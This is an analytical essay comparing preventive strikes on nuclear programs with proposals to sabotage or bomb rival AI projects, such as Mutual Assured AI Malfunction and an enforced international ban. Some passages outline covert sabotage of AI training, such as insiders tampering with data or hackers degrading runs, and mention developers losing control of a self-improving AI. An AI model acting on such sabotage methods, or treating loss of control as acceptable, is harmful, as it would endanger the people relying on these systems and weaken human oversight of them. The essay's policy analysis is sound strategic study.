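A program's technical progress alone does not explain whether governments attacked it. China and North Korea were spared, though both were further along than Iraq or Syria. China was a month from its first test when President Johnson decided not to strike, and North Korea had enough plutonium in its spent fuel for several bombs. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor before it had run, and Syria's al-Kibar reactor without knowing where Syria would separate plutonium. Of the four programs attacked, only Iran's in 2025 could have produced enough weapons-grade material for a bomb within weeks.

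The state of a program influenced when governments attacked. Israel timed its raids in 1981 and 2007 largely by when the reactors were expected to start up. In 2025 it also had a military opportunity that might not have lasted, since Iran could have rebuilt its air defenses. But governments did not always attack when an opportunity was closing. In 1964 American officials saw the test tower at Lop Nur and knew that they might soon lose the chance to prevent a Chinese test, but they decided to accept one.

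The attacker's vulnerability explains part of the difference. Israel is small and had fought Iraq and Syria, and its leaders described a single hostile bomb as a threat to the country's survival. The United States could expect its much larger arsenal to deter China. Taiwan, which had more to fear from a Chinese bomb, demanded an attack after the 1964 test but could not carry one out alone. South Korea was also more exposed than the United States, but mainly to the war that a strike might start, which was a reason for restraint. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also analyze political motives rather than technical stages, and judge the overall probability of a preventive war over AI to be low.

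Governments' decisions fit the target's weakness better than its technical progress. Among the countries attacked, Iraq was fighting Iran in 1981, Syria expected to lose a war with Israel, and Iran's allied armed groups had suffered heavy losses by June 2025. North Korea and China were not attacked; North Korea could shell Seoul, and China could strike Taiwan or American bases. Dick Cheney's views also fit this pattern. As defense secretary in the early 1990s, he rejected the use of force against North Korea, according to the National Security Archive (2017). As vice president in 2007, he wanted to bomb Syria's al-Kibar reactor, which was much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Syria had nothing comparable to the guns aimed at Seoul, though the attacks of September 2001 may also have made Cheney more willing to use force.

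The target's weakness only partly explains decisions to attack. Israel risked war with Syria in 2007 and Iranian missile attacks on its cities in 2025 because it feared a nuclear-armed enemy more, which is consistent with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that threatened states will accept severe consequences. The chance of a deal did not reliably prevent an attack. Clinton accepted North Korea's offer in 1994, but Israel attacked Iran in 2025 two days before the next round of talks.

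Six decisions are too few to separate these causes. In 1981 and 2007 Israel's target was hostile, relatively weak and dependent on a single reactor, so any of the three could have been decisive. The United States made both decisions to hold back described here, and may simply have been more cautious than Israel in those years. India's decision not to bomb Kahuta suggests that restraint was not unique to the United States, since India had fought several wars with Pakistan and had much more to fear from a Pakistani bomb. A government trying to avoid an attack could not have relied on staying below any technical limit in this record, because the same activity led to an attack in one case and negotiations in another.

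## How much delay the attacks bought

Governments that attack nuclear programs usually say the attacks gain time. Estimates of the time Israel gained at Osiraq go as high as Ehud Barak's 15 years, while Reiter thinks the raid may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* includes a Wilson Center estimate of "some three to four years". All of them accept that Israel destroyed the reactor, but they disagree about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left it alone.

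### Delay as the gap between two dates

The delay from an attack is how much later the state got a bomb, or would have got one, than if it had not been attacked. The delay is negative if the attack led the state to get a bomb sooner. Nobody can observe when the state would have got a bomb without the attack. In the four cases here, the date after the attack is also unknown, because Iraq, Syria and Iran are not known to have built a bomb. Any figure for the delay is therefore the difference between two estimates.

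Many estimates of delay start from the machines or buildings destroyed, because damage is easier to count than time, but this can mislead. Stuxnet probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges, but most of the machines Iran disconnected had not been enriching uranium. A bomb project also consists of many tasks, some done in parallel, and the slowest chain of tasks determines when it finishes. Bombing a uranium plant therefore gains the attacker no time if the state's designers would still be working on the warhead when the rebuilt plant delivered its uranium. *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon* (Skroch 2004) models a project with alternative routes to some technical milestones, and shows how its managers could finish sooner by speeding up the critical tasks. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues 2009) studies the contest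 between a state that wants its first weapons quickly and an opponent that wants to delay them.

Sometimes analysts have to guess even how much damage a strike did. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington research center CSIS, notes that analysts could assess the surface buildings at Iran's bombed sites fairly easily but had to speculate about the underground ones. A leaked American intelligence report from June 2025 suggested that Iran could have a weapon in nine months, while the US defense secretary spoke of "obliterating" the program.

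Nuclear weapons programs often fail or run late even when nobody attacks them, and another common mistake is to ignore this when estimating how much delay a strike caused. *Achieving nuclear ambitions* (Hymans 2012) reports that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects that states launched after 1970 had definitively failed, and that even the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. An Iraqi scientist later recalled that the aluminum pipes in the Osiraq reactor had flaws that would have cost some $25 million to repair. Shortly after Israel's raid on the reactor, the Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium there for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection. If that estimate is right, the raid gained Israel very little time, at least on the plutonium route.

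Estimates also go wrong when they overlook how the target responds. Amos Yadlin, one of the Osiraq pilots, wrote that after the raids of 1981 and 2007 the Iraqi and Syrian programs "were never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this deeply misleading at best, because Iraq went on to pursue a bomb by other means. Yadlin's claim is true of the Osiraq reactor, which Iraq never rebuilt.

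### A simple model

A simple model can include the target's response:

net delay = rebuilding time − time gained by greater effort

Suppose that a program needs L more years at its present pace and an attack destroys R years of work. Suppose also that the government then speeds the whole project up by a factor of s. It now needs (L + R)/s years instead of L, so

net delay = (L + R)/s − L = R − G, where G = (L + R) · (1 − 1/s)

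R is the rebuilding time and G is the time gained by greater effort. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real program.

Suppose a half-hearted program would need 12 more years at its present pace. An attack destroys three years of work, so 15 years of work remain at that pace. But the attack also frightens the country's leaders into doubling the pace, so they finish in seven and a half years, which is four and a half years sooner than they would have without the attack.

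A determined program three years from a bomb may already be working nearly as fast as it can. If an attack again destroys three years of work and the leaders can increase the pace by only 20%, they need five years to do the remaining six years of work. The extra effort recovers one of the three lost years, so the net delay is two years.

The attack does the same physical damage in both examples, but the half-hearted government could cancel out the delay by working just 25% faster, while the determined one would have to double its pace. A half-hearted government might also give up, or carry on as before, which would give the attacker the full three years. Attacking a half-hearted government's program is therefore a gamble on how its leaders will react. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox", which describes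 an operation that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. Iraq would be an example if, as Braut-Hegghammer argues, the raid triggered an organized weapons program where none had existed.

In this model, rebuilding time means the time needed to restore the fastest remaining route to a bomb, which may be much shorter than the time needed to replace everything the attackers destroyed. The model fits poorly when a government has the means to build a bomb but has not decided to, as US intelligence agencies thought was true of Iran in early 2025. Such a government might never build a bomb if it isn't attacked, and an attack might persuade it to build one.

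### Kreps and Fuhrmann's comparison of 16 attacks

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) provides the fullest comparison of results. It examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to assess whether each delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. It analyzes peacetime raids separately from attacks during ongoing wars.

They concluded that the peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. The wartime attacks achieved less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the most important sites were. Fuhrmann's survey gives examples of both problems. British commandos failed in their 1942 raid on the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear project. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant but set back production by only a few months. In 1991 many American bombs missed their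 targets in Iraq, and some nuclear sites escaped damage partly because the United States did not know about them.

Besides doing physical damage, a strike can "stigmatize" a program and make foreign suppliers less willing to help it, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps's (2012) summary of their research, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. Their example is France, which they say refused to aid Iraq's nuclear program after the Osiraq raid. But that refusal became final only when talks on rebuilding the reactor collapsed. Reiter doubts that the raid explains why France insisted on supplying only low-enriched fuel for any replacement, since President François Mitterrand already favored tighter export controls.

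Other suppliers were less reluctant. According to Reiter, Iraq obtained in the 1980s a Japanese high-speed camera, German X-ray equipment and a Yugoslav-built plant for separating isotopes with magnets. The raid may have made it harder for Iraq to buy another reactor, but Iraq could still buy what it needed for a different route to a bomb.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime attacks since 1941, the raids on Osiraq and al-Kibar. The finding that peacetime attacks cause a modest delay therefore depends on two cases, and historians dispute one of them. Because the finding comes from those two raids, it can't be used as independent evidence to check their histories.

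Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that delayed a bomb came well before the danger was imminent, when international law gives the attacker the least support. Attacking early has practical advantages because the target has fewer sites and less expertise. But in the model above, it also gives the target more years to make up for the damage through greater effort.

In a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer offers a plausible hypothesis to reconcile these points. She suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A state with very little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. A state that is partway to making its own fissile material may be discouraged, or may become more determined to have a deterrent. A state that can already make fissile material, as Iran could, has invested heavily in doing so and has influential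 people who want to continue, so an attack may hasten a bomb. She notes that the target's wider security situation also matters.

### The four cases side by side

*What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), an analysis for the Israeli news site ynet, gives a newer estimate for Iran than those of June 2025. It puts the delay after the second war at three to five years, but notes that the uranium was still there.

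| Attack | What it destroyed | Estimates of the delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osiraq, 1981 | A reactor close to completion, but not its fuel | From none, or an acceleration, to 15 years | A larger secret program, which inspectors dismantled after the 1991 war |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Syria's only known plutonium reactor | No agreed figure | No known rebuilding; civil war from 2011 |
| Stuxnet, 2007–10 | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges | Up to two years; the evidence best fits a year or less in expanding the plant | More centrifuges and a growing uranium stock |
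| Iran, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants and a uranium metal plant | From a few months to "many years"; three to five years after the second war | No visible repair of the bombed sites, no inspection of the uranium, and a second war |

These estimates measure different things. Barak's 15 years covers the whole Iraqi program, the Stuxnet figure covers one plant, and the shortest estimate for 2025 covers how soon Iran could resume work with what it had left. Only the strike on al-Kibar was followed by a long period with no known attempt to build a bomb.

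### What made some delays last longer

Israel needed to destroy only one site in Iraq and one in Syria to block the route to a bomb that it feared. Iran had no such single site. Before the 2025 war, the Washington Institute expected an attack to require a lengthy campaign, because the key installations were spread over more than half a dozen sites and some would probably survive. Having a single target makes a raid easier, but it does not explain why Syria apparently stopped its program after the attack while Iraq continued.

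Dependence on foreign help explains more of that difference, since Syria relied on North Korea for its reactor while Iraq could turn to enrichment. Even Iraq could not easily replace Osiraq. After France declined to rebuild it, Iraq began a secret heavy-water reactor project in 1985. Reiter reports that the project never got beyond theoretical studies, and that Iraq seems to have abandoned it in 1988 because uranium enrichment needed the same resources. The raid therefore appears to have closed the plutonium route for many years but delayed an Iraqi bomb by much less.

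Nuclear material that survives a strike shortens the delay only if the state can still use it. Syria's hidden fuel rods could not yield plutonium without a reactor, whereas Iran's uranium, already enriched to 60%, needs only a small centrifuge plant to reach weapons grade. As War on the Rocks points out, strikes can destroy facilities but cannot account for material that a state has already produced.

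Strikes can destroy a plant more easily than the expertise behind it. Danny Citrinowicz argues in the European Leadership Network's *Significant achievements yet Iran’s nuclear challenge remains unresolved* that force "cannot erase nuclear knowledge from a determined state". Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012 that Iran had the skilled people to rebuild bombed facilities fairly quickly. The lack of visible repairs since June 2025 does not settle whether their prediction was right, because Iran may have chosen not to rebuild at those sites.

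The prospect of further attacks can extend a delay. After the Allies bombed the Norwegian plant, Germany tried in 1944 to move heavy water and equipment out of Norway by ferry, but saboteurs sank the ferry. By September 2026, President Donald Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain, the tunnel complex near Natanz, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). Such threats give Iran a reason not to put new centrifuges there. But the attacker has to keep watching and be willing to fight again. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes offer a lasting solution, and notes that Iran, Iraq and Libya have all offered to trade nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States.

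Iraq after 1991 is the clearest case of inspection making a delay last, because inspectors dismantled what American bombing had missed. The inspectors had access because Iraq had lost a war, so an attacker cannot expect similar access after a single raid. Neither the Osiraq raid nor the strikes of June 2025 led to closer inspection.

Delay can also matter because of what happens in the meantime. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official whom Reiter quotes, argues that the Osiraq raid delayed Iraq just long enough for war and sanctions to keep it from ever getting a bomb. If he is right, a fairly short delay had a permanent effect, but that depended on Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait nine years later, which Israel could not have planned for in 1981.

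Four cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions contributes. Two of them involve the same Iranian program, and Israel took part in at least three. Attackers also choose targets they think they can destroy, so the record may make strikes look more effective than they would be against other programs. Iran's case is also unresolved. If Iran builds a bomb in 2027, the June 2025 strikes will seem to have delayed it only briefly, or even to have encouraged it. If it never builds one, many people will credit the strikes, although a later agreement, a change of leaders or the second war might have mattered more.

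## Proposals to sabotage or strike AI projects

There is no public evidence that a government has attacked another country's AI project to stop it from building more capable systems. But since 2023, several writers have argued that governments will do so, or should prepare to. They differ over who would decide that a project had become too dangerous. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each rival would judge for itself, as Israel did before bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Supporters of an international ban would leave enforcement to the member countries. A 2026 report from a Washington think tank recommends that the US government work out in advance when it would act against China.

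### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, they predict that great powers will sabotage the AI projects of any rival that seems about to gain sole control of superintelligence. They recommend turning this threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence with rules that both sides understand.

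The prediction rests on intelligence recursion, meaning AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, with each generation building the next. A country that started a recursion a few months ahead of its rivals might finish it years ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such a country could develop missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons faster than other countries could counter them, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on promises of restraint. The developers might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger even their allies. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they fear how the country would use the AI or what the AI would do out of its control.

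*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating responses, beginning with espionage to learn what a rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage. Insiders might tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly degrade the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and his coauthors compare this step with Stuxnet, but Stuxnet probably delayed Iran by a year at most, which makes it a poor model for an attacker that needs a large effect. If covert methods failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

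To make the threat of sabotage more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to discuss which activities would provoke an attack and to respond to those activities in steps. They also want states to accept inspection and to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that others see it as escalation. They hope this would hold off a dangerous race for some years, until governments can verify each other's conduct under an agreement.

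### The comparison with Iran

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objected that retaliation would be less reliable in AI and attackers harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because the attack comes before the rival's project succeeds. They called this "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

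The strikes on Iran were preventive rather than pre-emptive, but they are still a good comparison for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they show problems that MAIM would also face. Israel and the US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Iran was building a bomb, even though they had precise measurements of its uranium. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again five months after Hendrycks and Khoja wrote.

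Iran's case is also mixed evidence about deterrence. Years of Israeli and American threats did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60%, though they may have helped keep it from deciding to build a weapon. If threats of sabotage worked equally well in AI, a rival might assemble everything it needed for a recursion and stop just short of starting one.

### Strikes to enforce a ban

In a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis points out that this approach assumes outsiders can monitor some level of AI progress, and that stopping a project at that level would prevent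 smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI researchers later drafted such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. The draft allows members, as a last resort, to take "protective actions" against a violator, including sabotage and military force.

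Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bombs a rival's data center may be trying to protect itself or to get ahead, and the rival cannot easily tell which. The attacker's motives would be less suspect if it had joined a ban and accepted the same limit itself. But a country that had refused to join the ban could be bombed for breaking a rule it never accepted.

Even under an agreement to ban AI projects, individual governments might still decide for themselves whether to attack a violator. Israel attacked Iran in 2025 the day after the IAEA's board supported further talks. Inspectors for an AI ban might likewise publish a finding and have no control over which member acted on it. If the violator were the United States or China, the other members might be unable to act at all.

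### The CNAS report of August 2026

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the third proposal, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). His threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks. The paper recommends that the US government hold a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might stop China from developing AGI, but does not recommend bombing China. It also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China on AI, tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

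In the body of the report, Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He also considers bombing data centers, including before China has AGI. He calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com. At an online event a week after publication, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

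Stokes wanted officials to study strikes as an option, but some headlines went further. The title of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, is worded as an instruction. An AI-generated entry in a monitor run by the OECD, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), also presents strikes as the proposal. China.com, a Chinese news portal, called the idea extremely reckless in its headline. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centers over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

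Planning for an attack can reveal reasons not to carry it out. When American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, Robert Johnson's detailed analysis of the risks supported the case against it. A planning exercise for attacks on AI projects could have the same effect. But Chinese officials reading about the exercise would not know it had done so, and might take it as a reason to hide or protect their data centers.

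Stokes is also more doubtful than Hendrycks about what a lead in AI would bring. The CNAS report concludes that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. It describes China's interest in AGI as growing but mixed with other aims. It also warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, in which case a government planning to stop it would have no clear moment to act.

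### Whether outsiders could see a trigger

The lack of a clear trigger is also the main objection to MAIM. Abecassis argues that a threat can deter only if the dangerous activity is impossible without crossing some line, and the threatening state can monitor that line and explain it to its rival. He adds that the state must be able and willing to act, the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must respond to such calculations. In his view, MAIM fails because it lacks such a line.

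Hendrycks has suggested that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be a recognizable trigger. Abecassis replies that companies will reach that point gradually, with AI speeding up their researchers a little more each year. A state could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack. Governments could not easily watch for dangerous skills instead, since a model built to be better at programming is likely to be better at AI research too. Even its developers cannot fully predict its abilities, and they may improve them considerably after training by giving it new tools.

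*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The state could instead threaten other targets until its rival admitted inspectors, but he considers that unprecedented and close to blackmail.

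Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the MAIM debate for IAPS, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, but it behaves more cautiously than if it knew NATO would never shoot one down. Small acts of sabotage could also show a rival that it was approaching the line.

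These examples show that a threat can leave its threshold vague, but they are less helpful when the activity itself is hard to see. Everyone would notice if the American grid failed, and radar tracks aircraft, but a company could hand its research over to AI without any change visible from outside. A small act of sabotage would also send no clear message if the victim mistook the damage for an ordinary fault, as Stuxnet's makers intended.

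Nuclear inspectors could sample uranium and measure its enrichment, though this turned out to be a poor guide to when a government would attack. Outsiders have no equivalent measurement for AI, and the problem is worse when companies don't release their best models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. A foreign government that tested only released products would underestimate what its rivals had. To learn more, it would have to rely on spies, the companies' own statements, or outside evaluators the companies chose to admit.

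A few days later OpenAI suggested a possible yardstick. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

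perplexity = exp[−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ]

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a model that gave each one a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks and getting feedback. A company could then make its AI much better at research with little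 change in perplexity.

Altman and Brockman proposed limits for companies to agree on, not a trigger for attacks. Another drawback of using perplexity as a trigger is that a rival government could not calculate it without access to the model. Two governments could also get different figures for the same model by using different test texts. If the companies shared their results with an inspectorate, perplexity might still help show that they were keeping to the agreed limits, but it would be much weaker evidence that one of them had become dangerous enough to bomb.

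Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to watch. He accepts that this would delay some benefits of AI. In his reply to OpenAI, however, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had dominated recent gains in capability, and that public estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Outsiders can therefore see a large data center and still misjudge what its owner has trained there, and a limit on computing power would have to become stricter as algorithms improved.

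### How much time a rival would have

Abecassis points out that some forecasters expect even a visible recursion to move too fast to stop, and that waiting until AI systems are already doing the research leaves almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They say that if those projections proved too optimistic, governments could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier limit.

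Delaney notes that a very fast recursion might catch China unawares, before it could attack, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead, so China would have little reason to attack. MAIM fits best between these extremes, where progress takes months to years.

The nuclear cases suggest that a government might need months or longer to act. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor about four months after showing Washington its photographs, and Stuxnet reached Iran more than a year after its makers first tested it. A state that began preparing sabotage only after it detected a recursion could easily be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence agencies and military hackers to prepare well in advance, since their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and finding ways to disrupt it. Early preparation would shorten the response, but it would also put hostile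 code or agents inside a rival's projects long before anyone had decided that those projects were dangerous. The rival might discover the code or agents and assume that an attack had begun.

### Whether the threat would make a rival stop

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the US research organization RAND, doubted that a believable threat of sabotage would be enough to make a state give up its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed.

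Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Count the result of giving up as zero. Suppose that carrying on would bring a gain V if the project succeeded, that sabotage would stop it with probability p, and that being stopped would cost the state an extra amount C on top of the project itself. Carrying on is then the better bet whenever

(1 − p) · V > p · C

If sabotage destroys only the project, the state loses nothing else (C is zero) and should continue unless it is certain to be stopped. If C is half the value of completing the project (V), the attackers' chance of success (p) must exceed two in three to deter the state. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes V as close to control of the world, so deterrence would require an enormous C or a p very close to one.

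Abecassis thinks p will be well below one. Engineers who noticed that someone had corrupted a training run could restore an earlier saved version, and even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. The attackers could raise C by threatening cities, power grids or armed forces, but that would be a threat of general war.

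Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, leaving less for research. If states tied their threats specifically to recursion, the rival might choose safer methods. If it ignored every warning, those states would at least know its intentions.

The point about safer methods is the most persuasive of these, because it changes the choice that Rehman and his coauthors describe. A state could avoid a recursion and still keep the rest of its AI industry. If it started one, it might lose data centers that its whole economy used, so it would lose much less by giving way than by being attacked. But this works only if both sides can tell a recursion from ordinary AI research, and Abecassis thinks there is no visible line between them. The point about intentions is weaker, since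 a state may protect its data centers only because others have threatened to attack them.

Abecassis concedes that cautious leaders might be deterred even when the odds favored continuing. He also asks why, if MAIM already describes how great powers behave, nobody has seen them threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects, apart from controls on chip exports. The public record does not yet support MAIM's prediction, though successful sabotage might be secret, and governments may not yet take superintelligence seriously enough to act.

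### A target with nuclear weapons

None of the four attacks on nuclear programs hit a country that already had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both do. Delaney, who assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China attacks, lists what China might try, from the least to the most severe:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
- sabotage that nobody could trace, such as hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables
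- repeated assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- a nuclear explosion at high altitude, to destroy electronics across much of the United States

He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Cyberattacks between rivals are common, but nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. Because AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, the United States might also see an attack on it as the start of a larger conflict.

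Supporters of MAIM answer that China would start with the mildest measures, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. Delaney adds that the United States would find it easier to agree if China offered to slow its own AI work as well. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

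Their argument supports the prediction that states will be tempted to attack better than it supports the recommendation. A government that has announced how it will respond to a recursion may feel bound to follow through, even on poor evidence, to keep its later threats believable. Starting with small steps does not remove this pressure, because if cyberattacks only slowed the project, the attacker would have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed country and letting everyone see that its threat had failed.

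### How likely such attacks are

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the odds of each. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did that, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined chance of all three is about 25%.

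These estimates are one analyst's judgments. Raising each by ten percentage points would bring the total to 39%, and lowering each by ten would bring it to 15%.

There are technical reasons to doubt the first claim. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a much better hacker could not reliably break into systems disconnected from outside networks, and that no cyberattack so far has disabled a whole society. Delaney likewise thinks that an early superintelligence might be unable to neutralize a rival's entire nuclear arsenal, and that a few dozen surviving warheads could be enough to deter the superintelligence's owner. He and Wildeford also pointed out that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI, so neither might get far enough ahead to dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could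 turn a lead of months into a decisive one. But the prediction holds as long as China's leaders believe this, even if it is false.

Burdette and Demelash judge a preventive war over AI unlikely. This is consistent with Delaney's 25% estimate, because cyberattacks that delayed American companies by six months would satisfy his second claim without starting a war. The two assessments suggest that covert sabotage is more likely than bombing.

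Public acceptance of strikes on AI projects could change. Delaney considers missile strikes on civilian projects far outside current norms, though he notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. At least one state has already attacked data centers. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it was retaliating in an ongoing war, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

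### Making AI projects harder to disrupt

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, proposes an alternative that aims to deter conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mueller was an early critic of MAIM. The strategy draws on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Each superpower put missiles on submarines and in hardened silos so that enough would survive a surprise attack to make one pointless. An AI industry that could withstand sabotage would likewise give a rival less reason to attempt it.

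MAIM requires nearly the opposite, because its threats work only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. They include building data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could observe the projects and would not need missiles to stop them. For those who prefer the race, he lists hardened data centers and training spread over many sites. American companies also have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, whatever the effect on deterrence.

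Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily protected race would cause panic. The nuclear record gives this some support, since Israel cited Iran's fortified underground sites as one reason for attacking when it did. A country that began moving its AI projects into bunkers could give its rivals the same reason to act before the work was finished. It would be safer for both sides to build up resilience slowly and at the same time, but a government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence would have little reason to wait.

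## Whether an attack would delay an AI project

In 2026 Iran bombed data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine bombed each other's, and the United States and Israel reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran. All five countries were already at war, and none said it was trying to stop an AI project. The attacks give the first real evidence of how much damage drones and missiles do to a data center, how long services stay down, and how easily the owners can move their work elsewhere.

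### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defense institute. The sites belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems ruined more equipment. Payment companies and the taxi and delivery app Careem lost service, according to the digital rights group SMEX. SMEX also reports that Iranian attacks in March and April did further damage in Bahrain.

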